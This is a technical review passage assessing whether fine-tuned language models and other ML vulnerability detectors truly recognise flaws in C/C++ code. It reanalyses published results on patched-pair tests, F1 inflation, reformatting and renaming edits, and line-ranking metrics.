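StarCoder2's F1 was hard to interpret because its test dataset had few vulnerable functions. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using test sets with similar shares of vulnerable functions and changing only the safe ones. It merges DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes and builds two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The safe functions are patched versions of the vulnerable ones in one dataset and an equal number of unrelated functions in the other.

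The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They trained each model on one of the two datasets, either to give only a verdict or to write out its reasoning first. For the second method, a stronger model wrote the example explanations with access to the correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's commit message.

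The researchers suspected that a fine-tuned model learns to recognise code that resembles vulnerable code without learning what makes it vulnerable, which they called the "Semantic Trap". The results for Qwen3-8B are typical.

| Safe functions in training | Written reasoning | Safe functions in the test | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall − false-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
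| Unrelated | no | unrelated | 84.37% | 22.78% | 61.6 | 0.837 |
| Unrelated | no | patched | 97.46% | 94.38% | 3.1 | 0.727 |
| Unrelated | yes | unrelated | 61.22% | 26.73% | 34.5 | 0.674 |
| Unrelated | yes | patched | 63.42% | 59.70% | 3.7 | 0.609 |
| Patched | no | patched | 72.41% | 62.48% | 9.9 | 0.661 |
| Patched | yes | patched | 49.30% | 42.95% | 6.4 | 0.543 |

The model without written reasoning has an F1 of 0.8365 when distinguishing vulnerable functions from unrelated ones. When it has to distinguish them from their patched versions, it flags almost every function as vulnerable, but its F1 is still 0.7269. Someone who saw only the F1 scores might mistake this for a moderate decline in a working detector.

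We can work out what F1 a program would get on this test if it flagged every function. Let π be the share of vulnerable functions. Accuracy is the share of vulnerable functions flagged plus the share of safe functions cleared, each weighted by how common they are:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

The reported accuracy is 58.13%, so

0.5813 = 0.9746π + 0.0562(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.572. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.572 and a recall of 1, and therefore

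F1 = 2 × 0.572 / (1 + 0.572) = 0.728

That is within a tenth of a percentage point of the model's F1. The other four models trained this way had F1 scores of 0.724 to 0.729 and false-positive rates of 94% to 95%. Judged by F1, none of the five was more useful on this test than a program that doesn't read the code.

F1 also ranks the training methods in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues write that models trained on unrelated functions did noticeably better than models trained on patched ones in the cross-dataset tests. On the patched test, Qwen3-8B has a higher F1 after training on unrelated functions (0.727 against 0.661), but the difference between its recall and its false-positive rate is only 3.1 percentage points, compared with 9.9 after training on patched versions. It learned more about the flaws from the patched versions, although still not much, and its F1 was lower because it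 flagged fewer functions.

The high false-positive rate fits the suspicion that detectors learn which functions tend to receive security edits. In the unrelated dataset, as in BigVul, only the functions labelled vulnerable had received such edits, and a patched function is like them in almost every way except that it lacks the flaw.

The 94% may be too high for new code. Huang and colleagues say the two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, but the same model finds 84% of them in one test and 97% in the other, so the test sets must contain different ones. If the researchers split the datasets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the patched test set would have been in the unrelated dataset's training data. The model could then have memorised them and flagged their patched versions because they look similar. This is an inference, and the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.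 But memorisation would not explain why models trained and tested on patched data also separate the versions poorly.

### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning reduced false alarms on patched code, but it also reduced recall. Among the five models trained on unrelated functions, the false-positive rate fell from about 95% to between 40% and 65%, and recall fell from about 97% to between 46% and 69%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't produce a complete argument for a vulnerability labels the code safe by default.

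Reasoning mostly made the models flag fewer functions, whether vulnerable or patched. The difference between recall and false-positive rate was 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points without reasoning and 3.3 to 5.9 with it. For models trained on patched versions, reasoning narrowed the difference in four of five cases. The claim that reasoning mitigates the trap therefore needs qualification. Reasoning produces fewer false alarms, which matters to a developer, but it hardly improves the ability to tell a flaw from its fix.

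Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in models without fine-tuning, except that reasoning shifted them in the opposite direction, toward flagging more functions. On 187 PrimeVul pairs, a DeepSeek model without reasoning flagged 45% of the vulnerable versions and 36% of all functions, which implies about 27% of the patched versions. Another DeepSeek configuration, with reasoning, flagged 78% of the vulnerable versions and 64% of the patched ones. The gap between vulnerable and patched versions was about 18 percentage points without reasoning and 14 with it.

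Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the mistakes in the written explanations. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrongly flagged patched code, 32% of its explanations were wrong about the order in which the code runs, and 18% about what a library function does. These mistakes were much rarer when the model missed a vulnerability (6% and 5%). Misreading the order could make a model overlook a check that a patch has added. But a model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its verdict.

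### Harmless edits and the size of the patch

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models' scores changed when the code looked different but did the same thing. They altered each test function in seven ways, such as renaming it, adding comments or inserting code that can never run. Without reasoning, F1 fell by 0.039 to 0.072. With reasoning, it mostly fell by no more than 0.011, and in one case it rose slightly.

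The first group of models evidently reacts to features unrelated to the flaw. The second group's stable F1 is harder to interpret, because F1 depends on totals and can stay the same while many individual predictions change in opposite directions. A stable F1 is also weak evidence of understanding when the original score was no better than the score from flagging every function as vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues also grouped complete pairs by CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines shared words, syntax and the flow of data between variables. They expected small patches to be harder. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.50 on the most similar pairs (above 0.95) and 0.63 on the least similar ones (0.75 to 0.80). The rank correlation between similarity and performance was statistically significant for all five models but only −0.03 to −0.07, which the researchers describe as a weak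 but systematic bias.

Calling the correlation "weak" may understate the effect of similarity. Qwen3-8B's net score was 7.6 percentage points for the most similar pairs (recall of 47.0% minus a false-positive rate of 39.4%) and 28.2 for the least similar. Because each verdict is either right or wrong, a rank correlation can be small even when the average success rate changes a lot. The large majority of pairs were also in the more similar groups, where performance was poor throughout.

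This doesn't prove that the models use the amount of changed text as a shortcut. They are given only one version of a function at a time, so they can't measure how much text changed, and a larger patch gives any detector more to recognise.

For the models with written reasoning, performance did not vary significantly with patch size. Huang and colleagues warn that this may be a floor effect, in which performance is already so low that harder pairs can hardly reduce it. Qwen3-8B's F1 with reasoning was between 0.46 and 0.51 in every group. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that reasoning stopped the models from relying on surface features.

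### Frontier models without fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues argue that adding parameters alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but they tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so their experiment can't settle this. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk gave larger models the same kind of pairs. They did not fine-tune the models, asked about one function at a time, and took the majority of three answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 C and C++ pairs from several sources.

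| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
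| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs, and flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.667 on this balanced set. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs.

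On 200 PrimeVul pairs, the same seven models got between 7% and 18% right. Giving GPT-5.2 more room to reason didn't obviously help. On 90 pairs, it got 6.7% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 8.9% with 32,768, a difference well within the margin of error.

Still, the frontier models can recognise some fixes. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right in 177 of 196 cases (90%). The figure was 87% for Grok 4.3, 85% for GPT-5.2 and only 65% for Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Opus. The strongest models' main weakness was that they rarely gave the two versions different verdicts.

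Many smaller models did worse. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 61 other open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, and for 37 of them the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Le and Huynh likewise report pair accuracy at about chance level for X-LocVul.

There appear to be no published pair-wise results for the newest frontier models. We can't infer how those models would perform from the 94% false-positive rate of the fine-tuned models or from the results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. These results also don't apply to agents that can read the rest of a project or run its code.

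### Whether small patches are too hard for anyone

Perhaps nobody could tell many of these pairs apart. The versions may differ by only a few characters, and whether a missing check is dangerous can depend on code in another function. Ding and colleagues themselves say the task may be "asking an impossible question". Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure human accuracy on their pairs, so the models' scores cannot be compared with a human score.

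Some of the labels make a perfect score impossible. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) found a function from mruby, an implementation of the Ruby programming language, that appears twice in PrimeVul's paired test set with identical code. One copy is labelled safe because it contains the fix for one vulnerability, and the other is labelled vulnerable because it still contains a different one. A detector that correctly flags the remaining flaw in a version labelled safe is marked wrong. Wang and Huang found ten cases in which versions from the same project were more than 75% similar but had opposite labels for different vulnerabilities.

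We therefore shouldn't expect a detector to score 100% on pairs, and a low pair score alone doesn't prove that it relies on spurious correlations. But the objection doesn't justify the high F1 scores on unrelated functions. As with the top scores on BigVul, missing context makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B reached 0.84 by recognising flaws. The model may have used some genuine signs of risk, but a useful risk rating should usually fall when a patch adds the missing check.

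Wang and Huang also have evidence that many pairs become much easier once a model is told what to look for. In their system, Phoenix, one language model reads both versions of the function, along with the vulnerability description and the developer's commit message, and writes a short specification of what secure code must do. A second model checks each version against the specification. With models of 14 and 9 billion parameters, Phoenix got 64.4% of the PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 19.9% without the specification.

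Phoenix can write the specification only after somebody has found and fixed the flaw, so the 64.4% does not measure detection. The researchers reply that the second model never sees the other version, and that in practice people could write the specifications. But on this benchmark, the first model is instructed to write a specification that the fixed code passes and the vulnerable code fails, which comes close to giving the second model the answer. The experiment does suggest that small models can often tell the versions apart, and that much of the difficulty is knowing which requirement to check.

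Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the vulnerable version of each pair. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so choosing the shorter one would usually have been right. To rule this out, they looked at 564 pairs whose versions had nearly the same length. On these pairs, the probe's median accuracy across 67 models was 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. They also compared six models' written verdicts in the same way on the full set of pairs, and these picked the right version only 50% to 57% of the time.

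So the code of these functions contains usable information that the models' predictions don't reflect, but that information may not be about security. On 125 pairs where the patch removed code, the probe's median accuracy fell to 55%. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add, which is itself a pattern in the dataset.

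## Changing the irrelevant code, and changing the flaw

A security patch changes whatever its developer chose to change, so patched pairs can't isolate a single feature. Researchers can do that by editing a function themselves and running the detector again. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, give an example from SARD, slightly adapted here:

```c
void print_first(void) {
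    int *data = (int *)alloca(10);
    int source[10] = {0};
    memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
    printf("%d\n", data[0]);
}
```

The function reserves 10 bytes and overflows them by copying in ten integers, which take up 40 bytes on most machines. Inserting `if (0==1) return;` as the first line preserves the function's semantics because the condition is never true, so the overflow remains. Changing `alloca(10)` to `alloca(10 * sizeof(int))` removes the overflow and leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

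If inserting an irrelevant line changes a detector's verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe", the verdict depends on code unrelated to the flaw. If the verdict is still "vulnerable" after the flaw is repaired, the detector didn't need the flaw to reach it. Testing a detector requires both edits. One that flags every call to `memcpy` would correctly keep its verdict after the insertion, but it would also flag the repaired function.

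Editing the code and checking whether the verdict changes gives stronger evidence than attribution, because it measures the effect of a change, while attribution scores only estimate which code mattered. Testing with a harmless edit doesn't require a correct label, since the verdict should stay the same whether or not the function is vulnerable.

Testing a detector by editing code has limits too. If repairing a flaw lowers the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the label is still "vulnerable" even though the flaw affected the prediction. And a detector that doesn't change its prediction after one harmless edit may still depend on a feature that wasn't tested.

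### Repairs that left the verdict unchanged

Das and colleagues trained five detectors on SARD: the graph-based DeepWukong, Reveal and DeepDFA, and the token-based LineVul and SySeVR. The researchers wrote rules that recognise ten common kinds of flaw, such as a call that writes more bytes than the buffer holds. Their tool, VIPer, produced versions of each program that kept the flaw (for example, by making the buffer one byte smaller) and versions that removed it. The researchers checked the edits by hand in 363 of the 6,525 files.

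Only about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed a verdict, as one would hope. But about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw left the "vulnerable" verdict in place. The table shows how often each detector changed its verdict after a repair, and how its recall changed after a harmless line was inserted. The averages in the third column come from the paper's results for the ten kinds of flaw.

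| Detector | Verdict changed after repair, wrong buffer size | Verdict changed after repair, average of ten flaws | Recall after `printf("")` | Recall after `if(0==1) return;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 32% | 28% | −0.7% | −29.0% |
| Reveal | 0% | 10% | −18.4% | −21.4% |
| DeepDFA | 0% | 11% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LineVul | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| SySeVR | 0% | 30% | – | – |

The 2% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a detector that ignores buffer sizes will keep its verdict both when the buffer shrinks by a byte and when it grows to the right size. SySeVR's average is also misleading. The tool changed its verdict after 92% of the repairs to double frees (releasing the same memory twice), but also after 36% of the edits that kept the double free, so it was partly reacting to the editing itself.

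LineVul never changed its prediction after a repair. This is surprising because SARD contains its own repaired programs, so LineVul had probably trained on nearly identical code labelled "safe". VIPer's repair leaves the names unchanged, and perhaps the comments. SARD's comments include words such as "FLAW" and "FIX", and some of its function names contain "bad". When Das and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, LineVul's precision fell by 68% while its recall hardly changed. This means that it began to flag safe functions, which it had apparently recognised by their names.

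The training data probably also explains why inserting `if(0==1) return;` harms detection. In 326 files, SARD's own fix adds a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. A detector trained on these files can learn to treat such a condition as a sign of repaired code. DeepDFA uses only data flow, which neither inserted line changes, so neither line affected its verdicts. It was still not good at recognising flaws, since its verdict stayed the same after 89% of the repairs.

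SARD consists largely of artificial test programs, so the 84% may not apply to detectors trained on real projects. But the harmless insertions had a similar effect on Reveal with code from FFmpeg and QEMU.

### Reformatting BigVul

The most dramatic result for real projects comes from *Broken Promises* (2023), by Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues. They trained detectors on BigVul and then changed the style, names and control flow of the test functions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe functions cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

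| Test functions | LineVul | CodeT5+ | Reveal | LineVul trained on reformatted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.1% | 94.6% | 63.6% | 83.6% |
| Reformatted in Google's style | 59.0% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Reformatted, comments removed, variables renamed at random | 50.4% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| Obfuscated | 52.1% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 57.3% |

Reformatting changes only spaces and line breaks, yet it lowered LineVul's score from 93% to 59%. Reformatting the code in three other standard styles had the same effect. The vulnerable and safe functions in this version of BigVul must therefore differ in layout, and LineVul must have learned the difference. Renaming variables and removing comments lowered its score to the level of guessing. Obfuscation does both, and also inserts unneeded statements and rewrites numbers.

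To summarise the damage, Imgrund and colleagues average the scores over all versions, giving more weight to those that a language model finds more natural. If M is the original balanced accuracy and Mₐ the accuracy on version a, which has weight P(a), the "confounding effect" is

c = (Σₐ P(a) Mₐ − M) / M

The paper's abstract gives losses of up to 30%, but its results table shows a larger loss for LineVul. The model's weighted average is 58.7%, so c is (58.7 − 93.1) / 93.1, or −37%. Its lead over chance fell even more, by about four fifths from 43 points.

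Reveal's score was stable under reformatting and renaming but fell to 50.5% on obfuscated code, and the model may use other artefacts that none of the edits changed. Imgrund and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the stable score that Reveal relies on causal features.

One of their examples is a C function from PHP's source code that converts a variable to a number without checking its type. LineVul correctly flagged the function but highlighted a matrix declaration a few lines earlier. The most highlighted tokens there (`float`, `{{` and `}}`) occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions in the training set and only 67 safe ones. This comparison covers both classes, unlike the count of `memcpy` calls in Devign, so it shows a correlation with the label. After the researchers changed the layout and rewrote some numbers, LineVul classified the function as safe. But they wrote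 zero as `0o0`, which wasn't valid C in 2023, so that edit wasn't strictly harmless.

Reformatting hardly affected the line rankings. LineVul's top-1 accuracy, the share of functions whose highest-ranked line is a ground-truth line, was 40% on the original code and 36% to 39% on reformatted code. Random rankings scored 26% to 29%. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that CodeT5+, whose line rankings were also hardly affected, gives weight to the right code but makes wrong predictions from it.

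A simpler explanation is that the rankings have little to do with the verdicts. The rankings come from first-layer attention, as in the Detection Alignment experiment. The researchers trained CodeT5+ separately on original, reformatted and tokenised code. Its balanced accuracy on the unchanged test functions was 95%, 83% and 60% respectively, but its top-1 accuracy was 38.67% each time.

Training LineVul on reformatted code raised its score from 50% to 64% on vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian that were not in its training data, though 64% is still modest. Oddly, the retrained version did better on unformatted test functions (84%) than on reformatted ones (68%), even though the reformatted ones resemble its training data more closely.

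### Random names and misleading names

A detector might also fail on edited code because the code looks unfamiliar. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) compared random edits with targeted ones to separate this effect from learned associations. For the targeted edits, they listed the variable names and library calls most common in vulnerable and in safe training functions. They then renamed variables in vulnerable test functions to names typical of safe ones, and vice versa. They swapped library calls between the two groups in the same way, inserting them as code that never runs. The table gives the F1 scores.

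| Test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Names typical of the other class | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Dead code with calls typical of the other class | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

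Random edits reduced performance only slightly, so the unfamiliarity of edited code can't explain the larger losses from targeted edits. The detectors had learned which names and calls go with which label. This is the most direct evidence of spurious correlation in any of these studies, because the targeted edits add the suspected feature itself and the random edits serve as a control.

CodeBERT's predicted probability that one FFmpeg function was vulnerable fell from 0.95 to 0.23 when the variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` were renamed `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`. Rahman and colleagues describe the flaw as a memory leak. That label looks doubtful, because the function appears to free the memory if the set-up fails and return it to the caller otherwise. Whether or not the label is right, renaming variables shouldn't change the prediction.

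### Training on edited code

An obvious remedy is to include edited functions in the training data. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2024) tested whether the benefit carries over to other edits. They fine-tuned six models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on Devign and on the VulDeePecker data, and used 11 kinds of edits that don't change what the code does, such as renaming parameters or adding comments. The table shows the average change in score when they edited the test functions.

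| Training functions | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not edited | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Edited in the same way as the test functions | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Edited in a different way | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training on the same edit restored about two thirds of the lost performance (69.0% on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, averaged over the models). Training on a different edit increased the performance loss by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to the particular edits they train on.

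The additional harm is smaller than the percentages suggest. On Devign, it is 0.007 in accuracy, or about 19 of the 2,700 test functions. The lack of any benefit matters more. In a partial exception, the models recovered some of the loss when Risse and Böhme gave each training function one of several random edits but left out the edit used in the test. Some of the edits are similar, so the omitted edit was not always entirely new.

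The average losses on Devign are much smaller than LineVul's on BigVul, partly because the Devign models started closer to the baseline. Their average accuracy was 0.657, and calling every function safe would score about 0.54, so a loss of 0.025 is roughly a fifth of their advantage. Adding white space lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reformatting also had almost no effect on LineVul when Das and colleagues trained it on SARD. The dependence on layout therefore seems to come from BigVul and not from the detector's design.

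Risse and Böhme also tested the models on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, where accuracy averaged 0.434. A detector that couldn't distinguish the two versions would score 0.5, so some of the models did distinguish them but tended to label them the wrong way round. CodeBERT scored only 0.294, so the share of patched functions it flagged was 41 percentage points higher than the share of vulnerable functions it flagged. The fixes themselves are unlikely to explain this. The researchers extracted the patched versions from the repositories but took the vulnerable versions from the existing dataset, so the two groups may also have differed in format.

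There is less evidence on how harmless edits affect language models. *SoK* (2025) compares six large models with a fine-tuned UniXcoder and reports that robustness varies widely and is unrelated to performance on unedited code. In tests of *LLMxCPG* (2025), a language-model detector that reads extracts of a program, harmless edits lowered precision and raised recall on PrimeVul, which suggests that the detector flagged more functions, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable.

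### Averaging out the names

Rahman and colleagues designed CausalVul to stop detectors from using names. It adds a small classifier without retraining the underlying model. The classifier has two inputs, R and M. R is the detector's final representation of the function, and M comes from the detector's first four layers, which tend to hold simple features such as names.

During training, M comes from a different function that has the same label and shares suspicious names with the first. The classifier can therefore learn to take the name cue from M and the rest from R. To classify a new function, CausalVul combines its R with the M of 40 random training functions and averages the predictions:

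P(vulnerable) ≈ (1/40) × Σᵢ P(vulnerable | R, Mᵢ)

The 40 functions use varied names, so the influence of the names should cancel out. But R still comes from the complete function, including its names, so the method works only to the extent that the classifier has learned to take the name cue from M rather than R.

On unedited Devign functions, CodeBERT's F1 rose from 0.61 to as much as 0.66. Flagging every function as vulnerable scores 0.63, so a detector in this range can raise its F1 just by flagging more functions. Rahman and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities for vulnerable functions rose, which they interpret as greater confidence. Without the probabilities for safe functions, we can't tell whether the gap between the two classes widened.

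When the code contained misleading names, CausalVul raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.52 to 0.58 on Devign but only from 0.22 to 0.23 on BigVul. When it contained misleading library calls, CausalVul raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.57 on Devign. CausalVul was built to withstand these edits, and Risse and Böhme point out that Rahman and colleagues did not test it on other kinds.

CausalVul was also tested on projects outside the training data. With CausalVul, detectors trained on Devign gained one or two percentage points of F1 on BigVul after the shared project, FFmpeg, was removed. Detectors trained on BigVul and tested on Devign gained up to 14 points, and the paper also reports improvements of up to 200%. If a gain of at most 14 points tripled a score, that score rose from at most 0.07 to at most 0.21, far below the 0.63 from flagging every function as vulnerable. CausalVul reduces the harm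 from known shortcuts, but it doesn't produce a detector that works on new projects.

### Training on machine-written counterparts

The largest reported improvement comes from *VISION*, the graph-based detector trained on counterfactual examples. It covers only improper input validation (CWE-20 in the standard catalogue of weaknesses). A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each of 13,778 functions from PrimeVul with as few changes as possible to flip its label. Training on equal parts original and rewritten code raised the share of correctly classified pairs from 4.5% to 95.8%.

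The detector that started at 4.5% flagged almost nothing and judged both versions safe in 95% of pairs. The 95.8% has a more serious problem, because the machine-written version is the vulnerable one in 96.9% of pairs (13,349 of the original functions were safe and only 429 were vulnerable). The last row of the table gives the calculated result for a hypothetical program that flags all machine-written code and nothing else.

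| Detector | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original functions only | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Trained on half original, half rewritten functions | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Flags all machine-written code | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |

The detector's results are almost the same as those of a program that can recognise GPT-4o-mini's writing but can't analyse security. The rewritten code could well have a recognisable style. In the paper's example, the language model adds a parameter called `user_input`, and a detector could learn that name as easily as it learns `nbits`.

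This doesn't prove that the detector took the shortcut. The researchers repeated the rarer kinds of example during training so that machine-written code was equally often safe and vulnerable. A detector could get around that only by memorising the few hundred repeated functions. A detector trained on another mixture, with 60% original functions, reversed no pairs, so it can't simply have equated machine-written with vulnerable. It did flag both versions in 6.3% of pairs, which is enough to include every pair in which the machine wrote the safe version. Separate results for the pairs made from the 429 vulnerable originals would settle the question.

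The test pairs came from the same language model and the same kind of instruction as the training pairs. The researchers kept both versions of a function in the same part of the data, but they didn't split the data by project or test on another set of edits. The 95.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on other code, and developers' real patches would be a better test. Pintore and colleagues' proposal to train on Detection Alignment would need the same checks.

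### Changing the model's internals

In *Dissecting the Black Box* (May 2026), Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann studied Gemma-2-2b, a general language model with 2 billion parameters that they did not fine-tune. They gave it 472 PrimeVul functions, half of them vulnerable, and compared how its attention heads behaved on the vulnerable and safe functions that it classified correctly. The five heads that differed most all focused more sharply on particular tokens in safe functions. The researchers therefore think that the model detects signs of safe code, such as bounds checks, and classifies a function as vulnerable when it doesn't detect them.

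The same pattern could arise if the heads respond to function length rather than to safety checks. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so its largest weight tends to be higher in a short function. Vulnerable functions also activated many times more neurons, as one would expect if they were longer.

The researchers also switched off parts of the model, testing it only on functions it had classified correctly. Replacing the output of layer 11 with its average reduced accuracy from 100% to 6% on vulnerable functions and to 65% on safe ones. This shows that the model needs layer 11 for the task, but it doesn't show which features of the code the layer responds to.

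Al Atiiq and colleagues mention that one could test their idea by adding irrelevant safety checks to vulnerable code and seeing whether the model calls it safe. Das and colleagues tested DeepWukong and Reveal with a similar edit, a dead condition, but those are much smaller detectors trained on SARD, so the result can't confirm the idea for Gemma.

### Agents that must trigger the flaw

Harmless edits also affect agents that search a whole project. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, gave agents complete code bases with known flaws. To succeed, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one. An agent can't do that just by recognising a suspicious name, so a success is evidence that it found the flaw.

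The researchers collected 21 kinds of refactoring from real commits, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function. They applied these refactorings to the projects and checked that the original crash still occurred. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, fell from 63.3% to an average of 36.8%. The overall success rate across six combinations of model and agent software fell from 32.8% to 20.4%.

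Reformatting the code hurt LineVul but not GPT-5.6 Sol, whose success rate was 66.7%. Renaming identifiers cut that rate to 23.3%, but Zhu and colleagues note that confusing names can mislead a model. In a separate test, the agent could first rewrite the code to make the flaw easier to find. When told which edit the researchers had used, it recovered 25.9 percentage points on artificial edits such as renaming, but only 3.5 on the refactorings.

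The selection of tasks probably exaggerates the drop. Zhu and colleagues used only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code, and an agent will tend to do worse on other versions of tasks chosen this way. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 20 tasks, each run three times. Still, giving the agent four times the budget did not close the gap. In six tasks examined more closely, 80% of the failures ended with an input that didn't trigger the flaw and only 20% with an exhausted budget, so the refactorings seem to have led the agent to look in the wrong place.

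## Models built to name the vulnerable line

The detectors discussed so far mostly classified functions as vulnerable or not, and researchers traced the relevant lines afterwards. Other systems output specific lines themselves. LineVul ranks lines by its classifier's attention, LocVul generates the vulnerable line as text, and ANVIL flags lines that a language model predicts poorly.

### Scoring a ranked list of lines

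Top-k accuracy is the share of vulnerable functions with at least one ground-truth line among the k highest-ranked lines. The initial false alarm is the number of harmless lines a developer reads before reaching the first ground-truth line. Chen and colleagues also use recall at 20% of lines, the share of all ground-truth lines that appear in the top 20% of the ranking.

A random ranking can do well on the first two measures. For a function with n lines, m of them flawed,

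chance of a hit in the top k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

average number of harmless lines read first = (n − m) / (m + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lines from n. With 30 lines, two of them flawed, the chance of a hit in the top ten is 1 − (20 × 19)/(30 × 29), or 56%.

| Lines | Flawed lines | Top-1 by chance | Top-5 by chance | Top-10 by chance | Harmless lines read first |
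|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 4.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 7% | 31% | 56% | 9.3 |
| 95 | 7 | 7% | 32% | 55% | 11.0 |
| 141 | 3 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 34.5 |

If a vulnerable function has ten lines or fewer, any ranking puts a flawed line in the top 10. The third row uses the average length of BigVul's vulnerable functions and roughly their median share of flawed lines. Even there, a random top-10 list contains a flawed line more than half the time.

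Recall at 20% of lines is easier to interpret because a random ranking scores about 20% regardless of length. When Chen and colleagues trained a CodeBERT model with small disturbances to its representations of variable and function names, this recall rose from 56% to 65% and the initial false alarm fell from 6.2 lines to 2.8.

### Ranking lines by attention

LineVul (2022) was one of the first transformer models to rank lines. When it flags a function, it sorts the lines by the total attention their tokens received. Fu and Tantithamthavorn scored the rankings only on vulnerable BigVul functions that LineVul had correctly flagged. The table shows the results from their *LineVul Replication Package* (2022), where they applied the other attribution methods to the same classifier.

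| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Initial false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 4.56 |
| Saliency | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 6.93 |
| DeepLift | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 6.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 8.31 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 7.82 |
| CppCheck | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 21.6 |

CppCheck is a static analyser that reports only lines matching its rules, while the other methods rank every line. A random ranking would probably beat its 0.15 too, so attention's higher score is little evidence that it ranks lines well.

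The paper has no random baseline, but Fu and Tantithamthavorn report that 1,840 of BigVul's 10,900 vulnerable functions (17%) have fewer than ten lines. If the test set has the same share and each of these functions has a ground-truth line, they contribute 17 of the 65 percentage points automatically. The success rate on the longer functions would then be about 58%, close to the 55% expected by chance in the 95-line example. This estimate is rough because function lengths vary a lot and LineVul reads only the first 510 tokens.

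The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a median initial false alarm of 1, so in at least half of the functions a ground-truth line must be ranked first or second. Top-3 accuracy would then be at least 50%, but the replication page reports 31%. Functions without ground-truth lines may explain part of the gap, since they always count as misses in top-k accuracy.

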